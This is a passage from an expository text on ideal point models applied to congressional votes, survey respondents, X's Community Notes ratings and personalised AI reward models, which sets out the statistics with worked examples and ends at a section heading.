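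Seo and colleagues also tried a more common penalty, ℓ1, which increases with the size of the shift. It discounts a very surprising vote less, so the vote still affects the legislator's estimated position.

They prove that the shifts create no new identification problems if fewer than half of the legislators have any exceptions and fewer than half of the bills contain any. With the usual restriction on the mean and spread of the ideal points, the only remaining ambiguities are reflection and, in two or more dimensions, rotation.

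Seo and colleagues consider the condition reasonable because most votes are sincere. But the condition is stricter than that, because it counts members rather than votes. If half of the members each cast one insincere vote, the condition would fail, even if 99.9 per cent of all votes were sincere. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so the positions could still be right if it fails.

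The simulations generated votes for 395 legislators on 1,455 bills, using estimates from the 112th Congress, and then reversed up to 80 votes by each of four very liberal Democrats. With 80 reversals, the standard method and the ℓ1 version placed these four more than 0.6 units too far to the right, while the ℓ0 version stayed within 0.2 units of their true positions. With no reversals, the three methods gave nearly the same results. The test suits the ℓ0 version well because the reversed votes were on strongly discriminating bills, where exceptions are easiest to recognise.

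In the 116th House, the method moved Ocasio-Cortez from near the middle of the chamber to the most liberal 4 per cent. It allows exceptions in the minority party too, so it also moved some Republicans. Thomas Massie, a libertarian from Kentucky, went from being more conservative than about 76 per cent of members to being more conservative than about 99 per cent.

Seo and colleagues checked the method against the 13 votes that Lewis had listed as likely protests by the Squad. It identified nine. On the other four, the Squad's nays were less surprising because enough other members had also voted against expectations. The check is useful but limited, since Lewis had compiled the list from votes that NOMINATE predicted badly, which are the kind the method is designed to find.

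The method works better for legislators with a few large exceptions than for someone like the erratic senator in the table, who strays a little on everything. With 40 votes at each cutpoint, divided as in the table, its best estimate of that senator's position is about −1, only slightly better than the standard model's −0.84 and still far from −2. An individual error variance describes such a person better than a collection of exceptions does.

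### Telling an unpredictable user from a moderate one

Reward models already have an equivalent of the individual error variance in the reliability parameter k from the logistic formula for comparisons, which *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) calls a rationality parameter. If each person has their own k, multiplying by k is the same as dividing by s, with k = 1/s. Liu and colleagues report that several studies estimate a separate k for each annotator, but note that using one k per annotator for all contexts is a simplification. Someone may choose consistently about cooking but erratically about medicine.

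Most users of a personalised system will probably supply far fewer comparisons than a senator casts votes. The system is therefore likely to learn even less about how predictable they are, though this is inferred from the algebra and has not been measured on users.

Suppose a moderate user has an ideal point of 0.5 with s = 1, and an unpredictable user has one of 1.5 with s = 3. Each makes four comparisons with a cutpoint at −1, four at 0 and four at 1, all with β = 1. On average, the moderate user picks the more hedged answer 3.7, 2.8 and 1.2 times respectively, and the unpredictable user picks it 3.2, 2.8 and 2.3 times. Even if a system is given all the cutpoints and has only these two descriptions to choose between, it will be wrong about a quarter of the time when it picks the one that fits better. It will mistake the unpredictable user for the moderate one about a third of the time.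 With 120 comparisons, the overall error rate falls to about 2 per cent, but a real system would have to consider many more than two possibilities.

Comparisons with a cutpoint at 0 can't separate the two users, however many there are, because both users have a 69 per cent chance of picking the more hedged answer. A developer who wants to measure predictability therefore has to vary the cutpoints and include some pairs for which the user's choice should be easy.

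The methods for issues and exceptions are no easier to apply to a new user. Twelve comparisons are too few to estimate 74 issue adjustments, and when a system's estimate of the user's position is uncertain, it will rarely give one of their choices a probability below 1.1 per cent.

Developers could make up for a lack of data on one user with information about similar users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) models each user's attentiveness and allows a different prior for each person. In one of its simulations, users belong to two known groups with average attentiveness of 0.2 and 0.8. Relying on a user's group may work when the group predicts how carefully people answer, but Feingold's party would have been a poor guide to how predictable his votes were.

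The term "attentiveness" also implies that a user's unexpected choices are careless. A system that treats them this way gives all of that user's choices less weight, and shrinkage moves its estimate of the user closer to the average. A user with an uncommon but consistent principle would then receive more ordinary answers because their choices were unusual.

Developers also can't easily separate reliable users from unreliable ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's answers varied within a theme, compared with random answering. In the PluriHarms dataset, most annotators were more consistent than chance, but inconsistency varied continuously across annotators, with no gap between a reliable group and an unreliable one.

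One alternative is to report a wide interval. *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a fast way to calculate standard errors for ideal points. The results closely match those from a much slower method that repeatedly simulates and refits the votes. But the model assumes that everyone follows the main dimension equally closely, so its standard errors would be too small for an unpredictable person. An interval for a user also has to allow for different values of s. A system with such an interval could offer answers of different kinds until it had more data about the user, instead of committing to the most probable position.

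The system could also ask the same question twice. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark in which people choose suitable actions for a robot, assesses data quality by whether each participant gives stable answers to repeated questions. It doesn't count disagreement between participants as an error, because their preferences may differ.

Repeating pairs requires much less data than estimating s. If a user picks one answer 70 per cent of the time at random, two responses to the same pair will match 58 per cent of the time, and ten repeated pairs will all match only about 0.4 per cent of the time. A user with a firm principle that the model has missed would give matching answers nearly every time. The developer would have to space out the repetitions, since people may remember their earlier choice and repeat it. Matching answers would show that the user has a stable preference but not what it is,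 so the system would still have to ask why they chose those answers.

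## American survey respondents: moderates, or people who do not fit the scale

Political scientists fit the same ideal point model to senators' votes and to survey answers. A senator casts several hundred recorded votes in a Congress, often under party pressure. A survey respondent typically answers a few dozen questions in private, on subjects they may hardly have considered before. The model places many respondents near the middle, and researchers disagree about whether they are moderates or people whose views do not fit the scale.

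In *Moderates*, Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) use the minimum wage to illustrate the problem. A centrist might oppose both raising it to $20 an hour and cutting it to $5. The first answer counts as conservative and the second as liberal, so the centrist ends up in the middle. Someone who wants higher taxes for Social Security and the repeal of Medicare may also end up there, as may someone who clicks through the survey without reading. An individual error variance, like the one for Feingold and McCain, wouldn't distinguish these last two respondents.

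The difference matters to anyone seeking votes, because people who give mixed answers are unusually likely to switch parties. A candidate can appeal to them with centrist policies if they are centrists, but if they hold strong views in different directions, no single platform will satisfy them all because they disagree with one another.

### A model with three types

Fowler and colleagues try to separate these people with a mixture model, which assumes that each respondent belongs to one of several types and calculates the probability of each type from the respondent's answers. Their three types differ in the chance of giving answer 1 to question j:

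Downsian: Λ(βⱼ(x − αⱼ))

Conversian: λⱼ

Inattentive: 1/2

Downsians, named after Anthony Downs, follow the standard model, in which each person has an ideal point x on the left-right scale. Conversians are named after Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that few people organise their opinions into broad belief systems. Conversians have real views, so they favour some answers over others, but their answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to another. Inattentive respondents effectively pick answers at random, with each answer equally likely.

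The likelihood of a whole set of answers is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. For n questions, the inattentive likelihood is therefore (1/2)ⁿ. The Downsian likelihood takes one more step because nobody knows x in advance, so the model averages the product over the whole distribution of ideal points. If w is the share of each type in the population and L its likelihood, then

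P(Downsian, given the answers) = w₁L₁ / (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃)

The EM algorithm, which also fits the protest-vote model, estimates the shares, the question parameters and every respondent's type probabilities together.

A simple case shows which patterns of answers fit the scale. Suppose there are three questions, nobody makes errors, and anyone who gives the conservative answer to one question also gives it to every later one. Only four of the eight possible sets of answers fit this order: LLL, LLC, LCC and CCC. With 20 questions, only 21 of about a million sets would fit, so a centrist's answers should look very different from most other mixtures. Real answers contain errors, which make the difference harder to see. Fowler and colleagues found that they needed at least 20 questions per person for reliable results.

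Few surveys ask that many policy questions. Fowler and colleagues used the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large national survey, for each year from 2012 to 2018. They also used a 2010 module that asked 1,300 people 133 policy questions. Across all 285,485 respondents, they estimated that 72.8 per cent were Downsian, 20.7 per cent Conversian and 6.5 per cent inattentive. The Conversian share ranged from 13.5 per cent in 2017 to 32.3 per cent in 2015. In the 133-question module, less than 1 per cent were inattentive. Fowler and colleagues suggest that asking more questions may reduce the number of people wrongly classified as inattentive, or that the survey's unusual length may have changed how people answered.

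The 72.8 per cent figure includes consistent liberals and conservatives, who almost automatically count as Downsian. Near the middle of the scale, the average probability of being Downsian is above one half at most positions, and the probability of being Conversian is just under one half. Fowler and colleagues conclude that many people who look moderate are genuine centrists, while a sizeable minority have real views that no single dimension describes well. Giving less weight to respondents who are probably not Downsian leaves a smaller share of people in the middle and a larger share at the ends, but the public still looks far less divided than Congress.

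### One line against one point

Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a critique also titled *Moderates*, argue that the method can't support this conclusion. It counts people as Downsian unless they seem to answer at random or belong to one distinctive cluster. This is because λⱼ in the formula for Conversians varies between questions but not between people, so all Conversians have the same probability of giving a particular answer to a question. A libertarian and a religious supporter of the welfare state can't both fit the Conversian category well, although neither fits the left-right scale.

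Broockman and Lauderdale describe this geometrically. Downsians can be anywhere along a line, whereas Conversians must be near one movable point and inattentive respondents near one fixed point. A line can be close to more people than a point can, so some people end up in the Downsian category even though they are not especially close to the line.

A small calculation shows how this affects individuals. It uses 20 questions, ten on economics and ten on social issues, all with β = 1. Within each subject, half the questions have a cutpoint at −1 and half at 1. The calculation assumes that members of the Conversian cluster have an 80 per cent chance of giving a liberal answer to each economic question and the same chance of giving a conservative answer to each social question. The three respondents below each give ten conservative answers, seven of them to questions with a cutpoint at −1. The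 probabilities use the population shares that Fowler and colleagues found and a standard normal distribution of ideal points.

| Conservative answers on economics | Conservative answers on social issues | Best-fitting position | Downsian | Conversian | Inattentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 | 96% | under 1% | 4% |
| 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 | 96% | under 1% | 4% |
| 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 | 14% | 85% | 1% |

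The last two respondents are mirror images and fit the left-right scale equally badly. The model classifies only one of them as Conversian, because only that one resembles the cluster. It gives the other almost the same probabilities as the respondent who is evenly mixed on both subjects, because neither resembles the cluster and the Downsian formula does not depend on what a question is about. If the questions discriminated three times as strongly, the model would classify the first two sets of answers as inattentive instead, which would describe someone with firm views no better.

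Broockman and Lauderdale found a similar pattern in the survey data. They placed respondents in a two-dimensional space and coloured them by the type the original model had assigned. In every survey, the Conversians formed a narrow cluster away from the main diagonal. In almost all years, they were liberal on one set of issues and conservative on another, while the model labelled most people with the opposite combination Downsian. The cluster's location also changed from year to year, which is hard to reconcile with a stable group of voters.

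The original article's figures for 2016 to 2018 fit this description. Among Conversians, 93 per cent opposed using Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, to pay for abortions, but only 19 per cent opposed a higher minimum wage. These averages look like the views of a fairly specific group.

To estimate how serious the problem could be, Broockman and Lauderdale simulated a survey with 75 questions, five in each of 15 issue areas. They created three populations of 5,000 people. In the first, a person's views in one area were unrelated to their views in the others. In the second, ideology determined half of the variation in views, and in the third, it determined all of the variation. They then combined the populations and fitted the mixture model.

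| True population | Labelled Downsian | Labelled Conversian | Labelled Downsian with a middle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views unrelated across areas | 75% | 25% | 44% |
| Ideology determines half the variation | 88% | 12% | 24% |
| Ideology determines all the variation | 94% | 6% | 18% |

The model labelled three quarters of the people without any overall ideology as Downsian. It also called them moderates about twice as often as it did people in the other two populations, even though all three populations held equally many moderate views on individual issues. When Broockman and Lauderdale added a group of libertarians in another simulation, the model often labelled all of them Conversian and almost everyone else Downsian, because the libertarians had filled the only available cluster.

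The 75 per cent is not an estimate of the error rate among real Americans, because their views on different issues are at least somewhat related. In a further test that accounts for this, Broockman and Lauderdale generated artificial surveys with the same sample sizes and correlations between pairs of questions as the real ones, but drew every respondent from the same statistical process. The model labelled about as many people Downsian as before. Real respondents may still belong to different types, but a Downsian share of 73 per cent isn't evidence that they do if a population without types produces about the same share.

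### The case for genuine centrists

Fowler and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but they anticipated parts of the criticism in the original article. They present the three types as simplifications and say that a Downsian need not literally follow the model. The scale only has to describe the person's answers better than the alternatives do. By that standard, labeling a poorly fitting person Downsian is not a mistake. Inferring that a Downsian with a middle score holds centrist views is harder to justify, because it requires the scale to describe the person well, not just better than two restrictive alternatives.

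The article also argues that combinations of the Conversian and inattentive types can represent many patterns, because each respondent has a probability of being every type. But if Conversians have an 80 per cent chance of giving the conservative answer to a question and inattentive respondents have a 50 per cent chance, any combination of the two gives a chance between 50 and 80 per cent, so it cannot describe people who usually give the liberal answer.

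Fowler and colleagues also ran simulations in which their method accurately recovered the share of each type. Broockman and Lauderdale point out that the simulated answers came from the same model that was then fitted to them. The simulations therefore show that the method works when Conversians really are a single cluster, which is the assumption in dispute.

The evidence on the minimum wage is more persuasive. The 2010 module asked whether people would abolish the minimum wage and whether they would raise it to $15 an hour. Downsians with middle scores were much more likely than other respondents to reject both. Rejecting both is a centrist position on a single issue, so researchers do not have to infer it from answers about abortion or guns. The few inattentive respondents were about equally likely to give each combination of answers, including the incoherent choice to both abolish the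 minimum wage and raise it. Fowler and colleagues found a similar pattern when they extended the analysis to pairs from all 133 questions.

They also tested the labels on answers that 2,584 people gave in 2014 to questions the model had not used. They counted a position as extreme if fewer than 35 per cent of respondents took it. Downsians with middle scores took extreme positions much less often than liberal or conservative Downsians did. Conversians weren't especially extreme on these questions either, which is evidence against the idea that most of them hold strong but conflicting views.

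Both tests suggest that the group contains many real centrists, but neither shows how many of its members are mislabelled. An average can look centrist even if a substantial minority of the group is not. The second test also assumes that uncommon answers are extreme. A yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish between people on the same side of its cutpoint, so a person can agree with a large majority on every question and still want something more radical than any question offered.

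Broockman and Lauderdale cite earlier research, much of it their own, that found far less centrism. In one study, only 18 per cent of voters supported a policy more moderate than both parties' positions on the typical issue. Another estimated that left-right ideology accounts for about 25 per cent of the variation in opinion that persists over time. That figure is not directly comparable with the 73 per cent, which is a share of people rather than of variation. A left-right scale can explain only a quarter of the variation and still describe most respondents better than the two alternatives, even if all three describe them poorly.

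More recent evidence about self-described moderates is consistent with this. The newsletter Strength In Numbers (2026) reports that the firm Blue Rose Research asked thousands of Americans to describe their ideal party and used a language model to group the answers. Most self-described moderates wanted something other than a centrist party, often one focused on living costs or hostile to the political system. But people who call themselves moderates are not the same group as people whom a model scores near the middle, so this finding is only weak evidence about the accuracy of the scores.

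The two sides disagree most sharply about adding a second dimension. When Fowler and colleagues let Downsians have two ideal points, the Conversian share fell, which they took as a sign that public opinion has more structure than the original figures implied. Broockman and Lauderdale reply that they would expect the Downsian category to grow, because a plane is even more flexible than a line. Even if the second dimension is real, it doesn't show that people in the middle of the first are moderates, since someone who is liberal on economics and conservative on social issues may fit a plane perfectly without holding centrist views on either.

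### Weak constraint or more dimensions

Marble and Tyler (2021), in *The Structure of Political Choices*, distinguish constraint from multidimensionality, which this debate often conflates. Constraint is how well a person's positions on some issues predict their positions on others. Multidimensionality concerns how many dimensions those predictions require. A population can have weak constraint and still need only one dimension if the variation that dimension leaves unexplained is specific to each person and issue.

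Suppose that a person's view on each issue combines a left-right position common to all issues with a part unrelated to their views on anything else. Each question divides the population in half. If ideology accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in views, someone who knows a person's ideal point exactly can predict 90 per cent of their answers. If it accounts for 25 per cent, the figure falls to 67 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. A second dimension would not help in either case, because the remaining variation has no pattern shared across issues.

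If people's views on economics follow one position and their views on social issues follow another, unrelated one, a single dimension predicts many of their answers badly, but two dimensions could predict almost all of them. Constraint is strong in such a population, though a researcher who fitted only one dimension might think it was weak.

Marble and Tyler measured constraint and the number of dimensions by predicting choices hidden from the model. Ideal points improved these predictions more for politicians than for the public, but a single dimension was adequate for both groups. They therefore attributed the difference to weaker constraint among the public rather than to dimensions the model had missed.

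Marble and Tyler conclude that neither the agenda nor the incentives explain why politicians look more ideological than survey respondents. Legislators vote on bills that party leaders have selected and may suffer for disloyalty, whereas respondents answer questions that researchers wrote and lose nothing by departing from a party line. Either difference could make politicians look more ideological than they are. If Marble and Tyler are right, a survey made up of actual congressional votes would not make ordinary people as predictable as members of Congress.

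This finding helps explain how the two articles called *Moderates* can describe the same public so differently. One dimension may be the best simple description of most people's opinions and still predict many of those opinions badly. Adding dimensions would give a model more ways to fit each person, so it would classify more people as Downsian, but its predictions would not necessarily improve.

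Broockman and Lauderdale argue that better data would do more than a better model. They recommend several questions on each issue, including moderate options, and they want researchers to put the same questions to the same people more than once. With repeated answers, a person's response to question j at time t has the form

yⱼₜ = βⱼ(x − αⱼ) + νⱼ + εⱼₜ

The first term is what the left-right scale predicts. The second, νⱼ, is a departure from that prediction that recurs each time the person answers the question, such as a conservative's lasting support for abortion rights. The last, εⱼₜ, changes from one occasion to the next and is more likely to reflect carelessness or the lack of a real opinion. A single survey cannot separate νⱼ from εⱼₜ, so the mixture model had to rely on a strong assumption about the Conversians.

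### Users who fit none of the types

Chatbot users resemble survey respondents more than legislators. They make relatively few choices, no party tells them which preferences belong together, and nobody holds them to a consistent record. Their preferences, like respondents' opinions, therefore probably predict one another only weakly. This is an inference from political data, and preferences about answers may be more or less orderly than opinions about policy. Until somebody measures this, a developer shouldn't assume that a few dimensions will predict users' choices as well as they predict votes in Congress.

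Suppose one user always wants moderate hedging, while another wants heavily hedged medical advice and blunt answers about programming. The system may store a coordinate near zero for both. Moderately hedged answers will then please the first user but disappoint the second on both subjects. More comparisons of the same kind would make the system more confident in the second user's coordinate without making that coordinate more useful.

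Sorting users into types can hide the same mistake. A system that must assign everyone to one of a few groups will also assign the second user to one, and may do so with a high probability, like the 96 per cent in the table. That probability only compares the available groups with one another. The same caution applies to any model built from a few shared profiles, such as PAL, the ideal point model for AI users, which calls its profiles prototypes.

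Developers can look for such users if they record the topic of each comparison. For example, the two subjects in the table's 20 questions could be medicine and programming, and "conservative" could mean "more hedged". A user with one overall taste who chose the more hedged answer ten times would then split those choices 8 to 2 or more unevenly between the subjects less than 1 per cent of the time. A split like that is a good reason to store a separate preference for each subject. The check works only for topics the developer has labelled, and a user whose exceptions follow some other principle would still look like a moderate.

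## Community Notes: a deployed system with one dimension

The social network X fits a one-dimensional model to ratings from its users and uses the result to choose what its readers see. Survey researchers, by contrast, can refit their data with two dimensions before publishing if they doubt a one-dimensional scale. X's Community Notes programme lets volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts or adding context to them. Other volunteers rate each note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. X displays a note under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, a principle known as bridging.

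The programme began in January 2021 as a small pilot called Birdwatch, in which a note needed 84 per cent Helpful ratings. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the team that built it, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues explain that they wanted something harder to manipulate than a vote count because the code and data would be public. They tried several methods, including variants of PageRank, which ranks web pages by their links, and found that bridging did best in their tests. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) presented the method, which adapts a standard technique from recommender systems. X has since added many things to the method but kept its basic formula.

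### Four terms in one rating

The model codes Helpful as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. It predicts rater u's rating of note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the general level of ratings, iᵤ is the rater's generosity, and iₙ is how helpful people find the note regardless of their viewpoint. The factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a line. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. X doesn't ask raters about their politics, so the model learns the line from the ratings alone. The model is low-rank with a single component, so it has no ideal points.

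X's decision depends mainly on iₙ. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), which reran the main part of the public code, gives the thresholds. A note counts as Helpful if iₙ is at least 0.40 and as Not Helpful if iₙ is −0.08 or lower. A note in between needs more ratings. The fit minimises the squared errors plus a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each i and 0.03 times the square of each f. Since i is penalised five times as heavily as f, the fit attributes support to shared viewpoint wherever the ratings allow it.

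Suppose three notes have 20 ratings each, μ is 0.3, and every rater has average generosity and a position of −1 (left) or +1 (right). With the raters' positions held fixed, the penalised fit gives these results:

| Helpful ratings from the left | Helpful ratings from the right | Share Helpful | Note term iₙ | Note factor fₙ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.00 | Helpful |
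| 0 of 4 | 16 of 16 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.50 | Needs more ratings |
| None rated it | 20 of 20 | 100% | 0.12 | 0.58 | Needs more ratings |

The first two notes are equally popular, but the factor explains most of the second note's support. Its predicted rating is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 on the right and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 on the left, which matches the actual ratings. The third note's ratings determine only the sum of iₙ and fₙ, about 0.7, and cannot identify them separately. The model divides that sum to minimize the total penalty, which makes fₙ five times as large as iₙ. Twenty helpful ratings out of twenty from one side therefore produce a lower iₙ than sixteen out of twenty from both sides.

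The full system has many more parts, but none of those described here gives a rater a second coordinate. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a revision of the public documentation, describes a Core model for countries where the programme is well established, an Expansion model for newer ones and Topic models for particular subjects, all of which apply the same logic to different sets of ratings. The Core model is fitted twice, and the second fit keeps only raters with a record of recognising notes that bridge viewpoints. Another rule marks a note as Not Helpful if raters on each side of zero dislike it enough. X also holds back every note for at least 30 minutes, and for up to 180 more if a separate model predicts that the note will soon lose its Helpful status.

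### Fitting a second axis to 213 million ratings

In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) tested whether one coordinate is enough. They took X's public data from 14 June 2026 and kept notes with at least five ratings and raters with at least ten. This left 2.33 million notes, 1.07 million raters and 212.9 million ratings. They used X's formula and penalties but gave every note and rater two factors instead of one.

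The share of the variation each axis captured was not a reliable guide to how many dimensions the data had. Shuffling the rating values at random among the same pairs of raters and notes removed any real pattern, yet two axes still captured half the variation each. In the real data, three axes had shares of 36, 33 and 31 per cent, which would look like three equally important dimensions on a scree plot.

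In their main test, they hid 2 per cent of the ratings, fitted models with zero to three axes to the rest, and used the models to predict the hidden ratings. The first row of the table shows the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical prediction error, for ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Ratings to predict | No axis | One axis | Two axes | Three axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 0.3771 | 0.3085 | 0.2899 | 0.2892 |
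| COVID and vaccines, left out when locating raters | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 | – |
| Ukraine and Russia, left out when locating raters | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 | – |

The second axis reduced the error about a quarter as much as the first, and the third hardly reduced it. With shuffled ratings, two axes predicted no better than none. These results come from a smaller release, dated 5 July, with 55.7 million usable ratings, but the gain from the second axis was similar on the June data.

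A second axis could improve predictions only because it records what each note is about. Andreou and Sirivianos tested for this in the lower two rows of the table. They located the raters using eight other topics, froze those positions, placed the COVID and Ukraine notes using half of their ratings, and predicted the other half. The second coordinate helped more than the first on both topics, and shuffling it among the raters removed the benefit. The second coordinate must therefore contain something about people that carries over from one subject to another, which is strong evidence against a purely one-dimensional model.

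### Politics and trust in institutions

The second axis is harder to interpret than the first. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first as left against right, because notes on immigration, elections and climate spread out widely along it while notes on scams stay near zero. They call the second axis trust in institutions, such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Notes on COVID and Ukraine are, on average, farthest from zero on this axis. Immigration, elections and guns divide raters almost entirely along the first axis, whereas notes on Ukraine and on Israel and Gaza spread about as much along the second as along the first.

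The evidence for this label is weaker than the evidence that a second axis exists. The study did not directly measure anyone's trust in institutions. The second axis from the test on COVID and Ukraine correlated only weakly with the second axis from the main fit (0.26), and just as strongly with the main fit's first axis. The second axis may also partly reflect region or language.

The second coordinate might also reflect the ends-against-the-middle pattern seen in the Squad's votes. It correlated with the square of the first coordinate (0.26), as this explanation would predict. But that square and the raters' generosity together accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the second coordinate among raters with at least 50 ratings.

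Among raters with at least 50 ratings, positions form two clusters on the first axis but are continuous on the second. Dividing people into those who trust institutions and those who don't would therefore draw a boundary that isn't in the data.

### What happens to notes that divide people by trust

Andreou and Sirivianos then took the notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, and sorted them into five equal groups by distance from zero on the second axis. X had published 71.5 per cent of the notes in the nearest group and 11.7 per cent in the farthest. Based on the study's counts, each group holds roughly 22,000 notes, about 1 per cent of all notes in the data.

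The missing dimension does not explain the whole gap. The notes in the farthest group still had a low iₙ when the model had two axes, so X's current rule would have rejected them anyway. Andreou and Sirivianos say this and add that some of the notes may be less helpful. These notes also divide people, and a bridging system is supposed to hold back such notes.

Extending the earlier example shows when a second axis would change the result. Suppose 20 raters are split evenly between left and right, and each also has a position of +1 or −1 on trust in institutions. The 16 who trust institutions find the note helpful, and the four who distrust them do not. With only the political axis, iₙ is 0.50 and X publishes the note. Adding a trust axis lowers iₙ to 0.20, because the new factor explains why support came only from raters who trust institutions.

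Adding the second axis can also raise iₙ. If a note is liked by all four raters who trust institutions and 8 of the 16 who distrust them, iₙ is 0.30 with one axis and 0.44 with two. In both cases, the second axis corrects for having more raters at one end of it than at the other. In real data, the average iₙ for the most divisive fifth of the politically neutral notes was 0.58 with one axis and 0.56 with two, so these corrections seem to be small or to cancel out on average. They could still matter for individual notes, which the study did not examine.

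### Why the output can't reveal the missing axis

With one axis, a note that divides people by trust gets a factor fairly close to zero and a low iₙ, and so does a dull note that nobody much likes. These scores don't show that one group of raters strongly supports the first note, just as the coordinate of 0.08 didn't show that a chatbot user held an unusual principle. Andreou and Sirivianos argue that a system fixed at one dimension therefore can't detect the error from its own output. They cite Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks, whose simulations showed how polarisation can make several dimensions look like one.

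In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) compared X's single factor with independent estimates of political position in 13 countries. They used the position of a post's author to predict which side of zero the notes on that post would fall on. Position along each country's main political divide predicted this with an average score of 0.808, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using two dimensions, left-right and anti-elite, raised the score only to 0.813.

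This is good evidence that the factor captures a real political divide, which in Japan and Brazil also includes attitudes to elites. But it can't be evidence that one dimension is enough, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti were predicting a number that was one-dimensional by construction, which left little for a second dimension to explain. Andreou and Sirivianos found the second axis by fitting a different model to the individual ratings.

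A developer of personalised AI could run the same checks on stored comparisons, but would learn no more from the stored user vectors alone than from X's single factor. This follows from the form of the models, though the Community Notes studies did not test it on chatbot users.

### Elections, small languages and busy raters

Many notes fail because of problems that a second axis wouldn't fix. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 12 per cent of notes calling a post misleading reached Helpful status, and that notes about elections did worse than other notes from the same period.

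| Election | Election notes rated Helpful | All notes in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, 39 per cent of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation succeeded. These figures don't show how many of the rejected election notes were accurate, but some clearly were. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a false rumour from June 2026 that one candidate had received none of 24,000 votes. Contributors wrote fifty notes to correct it, and none appeared. Election notes divide raters almost entirely along the first axis, which the model already represents, so the obstacle is the rule that both sides must agree.

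Small language communities have too few raters. Notes in Greek had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. X published 7.8 per cent of the Greek notes, compared with 10.9 per cent of all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7 per cent, and only Hindi, of the ten language groups they examined, remained below the overall rate.

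The positions also depend heavily on a few people. The busiest 1 per cent of raters supplied 23 per cent of the ratings, and the busiest 10 per cent supplied 62 per cent. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that very active contributors are considerably more polarised than contributors in general. The model has little data on occasional raters, so the penalty pulls their factors towards zero. By the formula, a Helpful rating from a strongly partisan newcomer then counts almost as if it came from someone neutral.

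### Reasons to keep one axis

X uses a single factor to avoid overfitting, according to its documentation, and expects to add dimensions as the data grow. A second axis would need about 3.4 million new numbers, one for each note and one for each rater in the June data. There are 63 ratings for each new number, which is enough on average, and the larger model predicts the hidden ratings better. But X often decides a note's status before many of its ratings arrive. In early 2025, half of the notes that reached Helpful status did so within five hours of submission. Waiting for raters from both ends of two axes would take longer, and the system is already slow. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a visible Helpful note.

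A single axis is also more stable because it can flip but not rotate. Rotation wouldn't affect iₙ, but it would affect X's rules that sort raters by the sign of their factor. In practice, rotation seems manageable. When Andreou and Sirivianos resampled the notes 400 times, the main axis typically moved by only 0.14 degrees. But in the smaller fit without COVID and Ukraine, the data only weakly determined the direction of the axes, and X would face the same uncertainty in its Topic models, which use less data.

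The argument from manipulation is less clear. Bridging makes it hard for a group on one side to publish a note by itself, which Baxter and colleagues count among the method's main advantages. But *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which the existing algorithm suppressed many helpful notes and was very sensitive to biased raters. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) traces part of the weakness to the model giving raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology. Its remedy estimates each rater's quality and keeps a single axis, so X could make manipulation harder without adding a dimension.

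A second axis might make manipulation by a coordinated group harder or easier, depending on the rule for accepting notes. If a note needed support from both ends of both axes, the group would have to pose as people from both ends of each. If support from both ends of either axis were enough, the group could choose the axis on which support was easier to fake.

A single number is also easier for outsiders to check, which is useful in a public system. In December 2023, Elon Musk, X's owner, claimed that the algorithm kept a multidimensional vector for every user because things are more complicated than right or left. A contributor proposed a note in reply, citing the public code to show that it supported only one dimension (Birdwatch Archive, 2023). X's openness also made *Two Fault Lines* possible, but X keeps only its latest data release available. The June data are no longer on the site,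 so nobody else can download them and repeat the full analysis.

Baxter and colleagues' strongest defence is that a correct note that half its readers consider unfair will inform few of them and may damage trust in the whole system. This is a reason to require broad agreement, but not to measure agreement across political lines alone. By the same reasoning, X should also hold back a note that people accept or reject according to their trust in institutions. With only one axis, X can publish such a note whenever most of its raters happen to be on the side that likes it.

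## PAL: an ideal point model for users of AI

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, built a reward model for AI answers that starts from Coombs's ideal point model. It gives every user a favourite point, whereas Community Notes gives each rater a position on a line but no favourite point. The researchers had two objections to using the ideal point model unchanged. It needs a known measure of distance between answers, and nobody knows which measure matches people's own sense of similarity. It also estimates each user from scratch, which takes more choices than most users will make. PAL therefore learns the measure from everyone's choices together and describes each user as a mix of a few typical users.

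### Mixing prototypes

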